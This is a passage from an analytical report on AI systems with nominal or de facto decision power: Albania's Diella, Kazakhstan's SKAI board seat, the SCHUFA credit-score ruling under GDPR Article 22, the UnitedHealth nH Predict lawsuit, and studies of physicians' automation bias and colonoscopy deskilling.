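| September 2026 | Delina Ibrahimaj, economy and innovation minister | AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year |
| 7 October 2026 | Ibrahimaj | Use of AI in procurement to begin "within the autumn" |
| November 2026 | Rama | Work on building the new system ready to begin |

The first of these comes from Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* and the second from the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). If Ibrahimaj was referring to autumn 2026 when she spoke in October, she had brought the date forward by a year. She may instead have been repeating the 2027 target in fewer words. Rama's remarks in November fit 2027 better, though officials could introduce a smaller tool before the full system is ready.

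Neither these statements nor El País mentions a specific tender that Diella has evaluated. Most likely, it had not yet evaluated any fourteen months after Rama presented it as the minister for procurement.

### The people who configure the system

AKSHI, the agency that runs the Albanian state's digital infrastructure, built Diella. El País reports that SPAK, the country's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors are pursuing six other people, including a deputy police director and three businessmen. The allegations range from rigging public tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur, Gerond Meçe, to make him withdraw from one.

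These are allegations, and El País reported no verdict and no claim that anybody had tampered with Diella. In a separate case, SPAK accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders. On 6 February 2026, the Constitutional Court barred her from carrying out her duties, but the ruling concerned her office and did not establish her guilt.

The AKSHI case is relevant even if a court acquits everyone, because it draws attention to the people behind the software. Rama's argument for Diella is that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, which matters in what he calls "a country of cousins". But somebody has to decide which criteria an automated evaluator applies and how much each one counts. Suppose a system scores two bids out of 100 on price and on experience:

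| Bid | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | **78** | 75 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 76 | **77.5** |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from price to experience changes the winner. Whoever can make that change after seeing the bids can choose who gets the contract, without bribing an evaluator or altering a document. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned in El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system deploying it lacks integrity. In Diella's defence, written weights are easier to audit than an official's private judgement if the government publishes them before bidding opens and logs every later change.

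The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a worry in the region that political avatars could become scapegoats for unpopular decisions. On paper, the decree makes this harder in Albania because it names Rama as responsible for how Diella functions.

### SKAI's seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund with assets of about $96 billion, holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil and gas, railways, energy and telecommunications. In *First in the Region* (2 October 2025), the fund called the AI system SKAI a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents. It is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

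*Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. It first took part on 17 October, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired the meeting (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

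Unlike Diella, SKAI has reportedly done the job its title describes. The best account of how it votes is a briefing by Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). By 6 January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven agenda items. It produced an opinion on every item and voted accordingly. It voted in favour of practically all of them, "like the other members of the board".

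That amounts to between 18 and 42 votes. If the human directors were unanimous, none of those votes changed a result. Ospanov's "practically all" leaves room for an exception. A vote against would be the most informative to examine, but he did not describe any.

One vote on a board that usually agrees has very little chance of being decisive. Suppose SKAI sits with eight human directors and the board decides by simple majority. SKAI then settles the matter only if the humans split four against four. If each of them independently supports a proposal with probability *p*, the chance of such a split is

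70 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁴

where 70 is the number of ways to choose the four supporters. If every director tossed a coin, SKAI would be decisive 27% of the time. If each supported 95% of proposals, it would be decisive about once in 2,800 votes, and the chance of this happening even once in 42 votes would be about 1.5%. Real directors discuss proposals and influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the power of a single vote shrinks as agreement grows.

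SKAI's written opinions could matter more than its vote. A director who reads a well-argued analysis before the meeting may change his mind, and the minutes would then show a unanimous board. This would be real authority without formal authority, as economists use those terms. Ospanov's account does not establish whether the directors read the opinions before voting or whether any opinion has changed a decision.

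### Whether the seat is lawful, and who can overrule it

The AI's board seat in Kazakhstan may be invalid. The country's association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply, which TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported on 15 January 2026. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can sit on a board of directors under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies. The rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility, meaning a legal duty to act in the company's interests.

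The regulator's letter is an interpretation of the law and did not remove SKAI. The association also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment. The fund had formally notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange of the appointment, and SKAI was still listed on the fund's *Board of Directors* page in August 2026. Several of the humans are listed there as "Independent Director", but SKAI is listed only as a member of the board. If the regulator is right, the law does not allow the fund to give SKAI the vote it has given it.

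The human directors can outvote SKAI whether or not its seat is lawful. Other people have less visible control over it. The fund's managers introduced the system, a company in the fund's portfolio supplies the computer, and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model. A board is supposed to supervise management, but management and the government control the computer and model that this "independent" member runs on. As with AKSHI and Diella, anyone who can change SKAI's instructions or choose the documents it receives may have more influence than its title suggests.

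This concern became more pressing in November 2026, when the authorities detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, on suspicion of corruption. Zhakupov had sat on the board beside SKAI and had called its appointment a "quantum leap". Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"* reports that a court ordered his arrest on 14 November, which is not a finding of guilt. The reports don't indicate whether the suspected offences ever came before the board, so the case does not show that SKAI failed. But after a year with SKAI on the board, Bektenov and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev evidently still doubted that the fund's governance was sound. Bektenov responded to the case by promising stronger boards, audit committees and internal controls. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December Tokayev criticised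 the fund's ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month.

SKAI had also become less prominent by then. The government had made it the headline of the October 2025 meeting. A year later, the official account of the board's review of the same nine-month results, carried in Kazpravda.kz's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), didn't mention SKAI, though it may still have voted.

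AI could gain more influence over the fund outside the boardroom. The name SKAI also covers a wider set of AI tools, including a platform that works in real time with production and financial data from four of the fund's energy companies. In January 2026 Zhakupov said that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, as reported in Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. "Take part" could mean anything from drawing a chart to choosing an investment. But if managers came to act on AI advice without checking it, the fund would depend on AI even if SKAI lost its board seat.

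### How to tell whether a title carries power

An AI system's title gives it decision power if its decisions bind other people, take effect without a human countersignature, and change what would otherwise have happened. Based on current evidence, the two cases compare as follows.

| Test | Diella | SKAI |
|---|---|---|
| Do its decisions bind anyone? | The decree's clause gives it none to make | The fund counts its vote, but the regulator says only a person can be a director |
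| Can they take effect without human approval? | No, according to the government | No, since one vote cannot carry a motion alone |
| Has an outcome differed because of it? | No known tender evaluation | No reported case |

Anyone with the relevant rules can check the first two conditions. For Diella, a regulation requiring officials to award the contract to the bidder it ranks first would be enough. For SKAI, the equivalent would be a class of decisions that the board could not approve over its objection. A system that met both conditions would hold formal authority even if it had always agreed with the humans, because its first serious mistake would take effect.

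To apply the last test, Albanian officials could rank the bids in a sample of tenders and seal their rankings before seeing Diella's. If the final award often went to Diella's first choice instead of theirs, Diella would be influencing the outcome, even if an official signed every contract. Samruk-Kazyna's directors could likewise record a provisional vote before reading SKAI's opinion, and the fund could publish how many changed their votes.

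National statistics would be a poor substitute. Rama reported that 23% of Albania's public contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If the Albanian figure fell after Diella began work, the government might credit the AI. But the government is also moving purchases to a central body and revising its procurement law, and either change could attract more bidders on its own.

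## Advisory scores that settle the outcome in German lending and US nursing care

Albania's Diella and Kazakhstan's SKAI have impressive titles but have shown little power. A credit score can settle whether a person gets a loan, even though it has no title and the company that calculates it may insist that somebody else makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. In the United States, patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long people need nursing care. They allege that managers pressed staff to follow its predictions, but no court has yet ruled on that allegation.

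### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private company that gives German lenders scores estimating how likely each consumer is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman it calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's Verfassungsblog commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. SCHUFA added that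 it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal. The lender made the final decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

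### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court therefore had to establish that there was a decision, that it was solely automated, and that its effect was serious enough.

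The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble mentions "measures" as well as decisions and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court therefore read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's score was the product of automated profiling.

The Court judged the effect on OQ by how lenders behave. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice accepted this finding without investigating it. It concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

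The Court applied the words "solely automated" to the making of the score, not to the bank's use of it. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee reads the application and signs the refusal herself, as long as the bank refuses nearly everyone whose score is too low. SCHUFA does not need a formal right to refuse loans for the rule to apply, because it is enough that its customers rely on the score.

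The Court also argued that the opposite reading would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to provide the information it holds, and the bank generally couldn't provide it even if it had to, because it wouldn't have it.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law validly authorised the scores, because the law regulated their use but not their production.

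None of this entitled OQ to a loan or established that her score was wrong. The judgment came more than five years after her complaint, and SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the score.

### What the lender contributes

SCHUFA's defence is partly right, because the lender chooses which scores are too low. Suppose a lender earns *m* for each euro that a borrower repays and loses *L* for each euro lent to someone who defaults. If the borrower will repay with probability *p*, the loan is worth making when

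*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* > *L* / (*L* + *m*)

A lender that earns 10 cents and loses 70 should refuse anyone with less than an 87.5% chance of repaying. If OQ's 85.96% were her chance of repaying, this lender would turn her down. A lender that loses only 60 cents on a default would set the limit at about 85.7% and accept her. (These amounts are invented, and the judgment gives no cut-off for the lender that refused her.)

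The lender thus affects the outcome by choosing a cut-off, but it chooses once, for all applicants. After that, only the score distinguishes one applicant from another. If the lender applies the cut-off automatically, nobody at the lender considers whether OQ in particular would repay.

A cut-off rule also makes formal authority harder to distinguish from de facto dependence. If a bank's written policy requires staff to refuse everyone below 87.5%, the bank has expressly made the score decisive, which gives it formal authority inside the bank. If staff may approve such applicants but no longer consider doing so, the bank depends on the score de facto. The Court's test covers both banks because it is based on how strongly the lender relies on the score, regardless of the lender's policy.

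### How well the rule works

The Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly" or "almost all". A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, and one that refuses half probably doesn't. A fixed percentage would be clearer but easier to evade. If the threshold were 95%, a lender could avoid the rule by approving six low-scoring applicants in every hundred.

A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of reliance. Suppose four lenders each receive 100 applications from people with low scores.

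| Lender | What happens to applicants with low scores | Refusals | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software refuses them automatically | 100 | Yes |
| B | An officer reads each file but almost never departs from the score | 97 | Yes |
| C | An officer weighs the score against income and savings | 70 | Unclear |
| D | An officer decides from the bank's own records before seeing the score | 97 | No |

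Lenders B and D refuse equally often, possibly because people with low scores have other financial problems that a careful officer would find anyway. To tell the two lenders apart, an investigator could compare applicants just below the score that B treats as adequate with applicants just above it, since the two groups carry almost the same risk. If B refuses 97% of the first group and 40% of the second, the score causes most of the difference. At D, the refusal rate would fall gradually as scores rose.

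Genicot welcomes the judgment but objects that it makes a score's legal status depend on how the buyer uses it. The same score could be a decision when lender A uses it and only information when lender C does. If lender C later introduced a cut-off, SCHUFA could become subject to Article 22 without changing anything itself.

He adds that this is hard to apply in practice. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making before processing their data. At that point, a credit agency may not know how its customers will use the score, and those customers can include employers and insurers as well as lenders.

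One solution he suggests is to treat every credit agency score as a decision, which would remove the uncertainty. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee and describe the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the buyer will use the scores. But Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so treating every score as a decision in Europe would extend the prohibition to scores that hardly influence anyone. A duty to explain every score, with the prohibition kept for decisive ones, would avoid that problem.

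Credit agencies can also reduce their uncertainty about how customers use scores. SCHUFA could require its customers by contract to disclose any cut-off they use and to report changes. It would have to trust their answers, but it should already expect banks to use its scores to refuse loans.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects that the proposal's treatment of the exception for contracts would let a company justify an automated decision as "necessary" simply because it had designed its service around automation. Producing a decisive score would presumably still be a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, but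 companies could more easily make such decisions lawfully.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must both agree to the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes changes on matters such as pseudonymised data, scientific research, AI development and cookies. This is consistent with the Council having left Article 22 alone, but doesn't confirm it.

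Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, as The Paypers reported in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The privacy group noyb, in *Ranking*, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and privacy parts of the package. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org, on its *Digitaler Omnibus* page, still described the data protection changes as planned. The Commission's amendment therefore remained a proposal going into December 2026, and the version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted in 2023 still applied. (The EU adopted the package's separate AI rules in June.)

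### The allegations about nH Predict

Many older Americans get their public health insurance, Medicare, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, a patient may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how much of this to cover. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth (renamed Home & Community Care in 2024) built a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need this care. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurer in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database.

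The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, an algorithm then determined that he needed no more. His family disagreed and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

The most important allegation is that managers set a target for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The health news outlet STAT reported this from internal documents, as InsuranceNewsNet recounts in *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the target to 2023 and writes that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought.

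A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. If the tool predicts 19 days, 1% is about four and a half hours, so one extra day is more than five times the margin. The target may instead have applied to an employee's average, in which case someone with 50 such patients could add about nine days in total before having to shorten other stays. This would allow an occasional exception, but an employee who thought the tool was generally too strict could not act on that view.

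### What the denial and reversal figures measure

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Social media posts often describe this figure as the tool's "90% error rate". The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of the patients who were denied, then patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, and the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 998 were wrong.

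Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to approve care in advance. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered gives totals for all the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers considered in 2023.

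| Decisions | Status of the figures | Share denied | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials linked to nH Predict | Allegation in the lawsuit | Not given | 0.2% of patients | About 90% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | Finding by the inspector general | 12% of requests | 18% of denials | 95% |
| The half of those requests that naviHealth processed | Finding by the inspector general | 14% of requests | Not given | 97% |
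| All Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval, 2023 | Reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered | About 6% (3.2 million of nearly 50 million) | About 12% of denials | More than 80% |

The 19 insurers denied about 120 of every 1,000 admission requests. Patients or their healthcare providers appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21. Between 17% and 99% of all the denials were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the 98 unappealed ones were correct. The 95% success rate on appeal doesn't narrow this range, because it covers only the denials that were appealed.

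The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. Their doctors may also have sent new documents, so the first refusal could have been reasonable given the information available at the time. But a frail patient with a good case may lack the energy to appeal. The inspector general concluded that some patients initially could not get care they needed, and that the unchallenged denials were also concerning.

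NaviHealth refused a larger share of requests than insurers that processed requests themselves, which refused 11%, and other contractors, which refused 9%. The difference could reflect stricter decisions, different patients or both. The inspector general recommended that the agency that runs Medicare investigate it. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed.

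These findings do not confirm the allegations about nH Predict. They concern admission to nursing facilities, while the lawsuit centres on a tool that predicts how long care should last. The inspector general's published findings also do not attribute the denials to any algorithm. naviHealth's refusals were rarely upheld on appeal, which is a reason to investigate its decisions but does not establish the cause.

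InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* quotes a critic who complained that the inspector general's work ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. He cited the office's earlier estimate that traditional Medicare paid $5.7 billion in 2013 for inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. Such spending is a good reason for insurers to review requests, but it does not explain why they reversed nearly all the nursing facility refusals that patients challenged.

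### The company's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict determines coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the company uses the tool "as a guide" to inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson added that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

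SCHUFA similarly argued that lenders made the decisions. UnitedHealth's statement could accurately describe the official procedure even if the alleged target existed. An employee might apply Medicare's criteria to every file and still know that her manager would count each day beyond the prediction against her.

The plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge allowed their breach of contract claims to proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). These claims rest on plan documents that, according to the plaintiffs, promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court therefore allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether the insurer had kept its promises (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

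Article 22, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, protects people against certain automated decisions regardless of what a company has promised them. The Minnesota claims depend on a promise, so an insurer whose documents never mentioned clinicians might not face them. Under the plaintiffs' theory, if UnitedHealth promised that clinicians would decide and let nH Predict decide instead, it could have broken the contract even where the software was right.

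On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the subjects include how the company built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

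The case has since moved slowly towards a ruling on whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger class of patients. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that point. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). When HEALTH CARE un-covered reviewed the case in September, the court had not certified a class or held a trial.

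### A cut-off rule and pressure on staff

A cut-off rule makes a score decisive because applications below the cut-off are rejected, perhaps without any employee forming an opinion that could differ from the score. Under the alleged target at naviHealth, clinical employees would still handle each case and could form their own opinions, but they would have a personal reason not to act on them.

When missing a target can lead to discipline, an employee who departs from a wrong prediction puts herself at risk, while following it harms the patient. Neither mechanism requires automation bias, because an employee may follow a prediction even when she is certain it is wrong.

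A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, describes a third way to reduce a person's role to a formality. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Doctors working at that speed couldn't have read the files, whether or not they had a target to meet.

The two cases need different remedies. A bank with an automatic cut-off could assign an officer to review refused applicants and let her approve some of them. An insurer with a staff target already has reviewers, and any it added would face the same pressure. It would instead have to stop judging employees by how closely their decisions match the prediction.

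Each mechanism would also leave a different trace in the records. A cut-off would make refusals change sharply at one score, while a staff target would make unusually many stays end close to the predicted day. If nH Predict's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five days, about 8% of stays would end within half a day of the prediction. If 60% did, the more likely explanation would be that the insurer was ending coverage to fit the prediction.

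Such records could make the tool look very accurate because they usually omit the errors that hurt people most. If coverage stops on day 19 and the patient goes home because she can't pay, her stay is recorded as 19 days, as predicted. Lenders' usual records also omit the most harmful errors, because an applicant they refuse never gets the chance to repay that loan and prove the score wrong.

The harm is often easier to undo in lending than in nursing care. A refused borrower can try elsewhere, although the next bank may use the same score. A patient who wins an appeal can recover her coverage, but not the weeks of therapy she missed or the use of a hip she broke after going home too early.

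To find out how often the scores are wrong, lenders could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how many repay. An insurer could cover a random sample of patients until their own doctors discharged them, and compare those stays with the predictions. Both experiments would cost money, and the doctors' judgement isn't a perfect standard, but the results would include people who never appeal, whom the present figures leave out.

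## Experiments on doctors who work with AI advice

Lenders and insurers rarely learn which of their scores were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving doctors cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In one such trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by about 14 percentage points, even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Studies conflict on whether doctors who get used to AI do worse without it.

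### Why the agreement rate reveals so little

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a doctor's final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is right in 950. A careful doctor accepts all the correct recommendations and catches 40 of the 50 errors, so she agrees with the AI in 960 cases, or 96%. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without checking has an agreement rate of 100%, only four percentage points higher, but misses all 50 errors instead of 10.

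A better measure is wrong-advice acceptance, the share of incorrect AI recommendations that people accept. It is 20% for the careful doctor and 100% for the one who checks nothing. A third doctor, who overrules the AI 40 times, each time when it was right, has the same agreement rate as the careful doctor.

| Doctor | Correct advice accepted (of 950) | Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | Agreement rate | Wrong-advice acceptance |
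|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most errors | 950 | 10 | 96% | 20% |
| Checks nothing | 950 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Overrules only correct advice | 910 | 50 | 96% | 100% |

If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and doctors accept a share *r* of its correct advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, then

agreement rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

With *a* at 0.95, moving *w* from 0 to 1 changes the agreement rate by only five points, and a more accurate AI makes that change smaller. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so the agreement rates with perfect checking and with no checking would have differed by 2.3 points. High agreement, like that in Utah's prescription pilot, can therefore occur with almost any amount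 of checking.

A doctor could have a low rate of wrong-advice acceptance just because she rejects all advice, so researchers must also measure how often she accepts correct advice. A doctor who accepts wrong advice might also have made the same mistake without it. To separate the AI's influence from her own errors, researchers can record her answer before she sees the advice, or compare her with doctors who received better advice.

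### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of physicians in Pakistan, 44 in total, recruited between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

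Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. Half the physicians were offered ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. All the physicians were free to ignore the AI and could also use conventional resources.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

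The score for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis fell further, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, physicians received 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three, they lowered reasoning scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the advice.

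The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In another experiment, with 223 health professionals, incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below a no-AI baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so its result shows that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training, not that training is useless.

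Experience seems to help more, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
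|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists therefore accepted wrong advice at most about 80% of the time, and the most experienced at most about 55%. The true rates may have been lower, since a radiologist could also choose a wrong rating that the AI had not suggested.

### Wrong advice with a citation attached

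In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors their AI made by itself instead of planting them. The system, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. For each multiple-choice question about dermatology, a physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

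The 46 physicians made 736 decisions this way, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can also be split by whether CORA was right.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing CORA's answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians gained overall because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. In the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%). This is a stricter measure than wrong-advice acceptance and comes closer to showing harm the AI caused, because it leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician was already wrong.

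Physicians gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The comparison is not randomised, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Still, the result casts doubt on citations as a safeguard, since a misleading one may persuade even doctors who check the sources.

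### Accepting errors and losing practice

All these experiments measure what doctors do while the AI is present, but de facto dependence also includes being unable to manage without it. In a letter to *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement at the bedside, from skill reallocation, in which doctors over time practise less of whatever the tool does reliably and turn to other tasks. They consider skill reallocation harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

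Doctors can accept bad advice without having lost their skills, and can lose their skills without accepting bad advice. A doctor on her first day with a tool may accept its mistakes although her own skills are intact, which puts her hospital in danger when the AI errs. Another doctor, after ten years with the tool, may easily recognise a bad suggestion but struggle to reach a diagnosis without one, which puts her hospital in danger when the AI goes offline.

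### Colonoscopy before and after AI in Poland

The best-known evidence on losing practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

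*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

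| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

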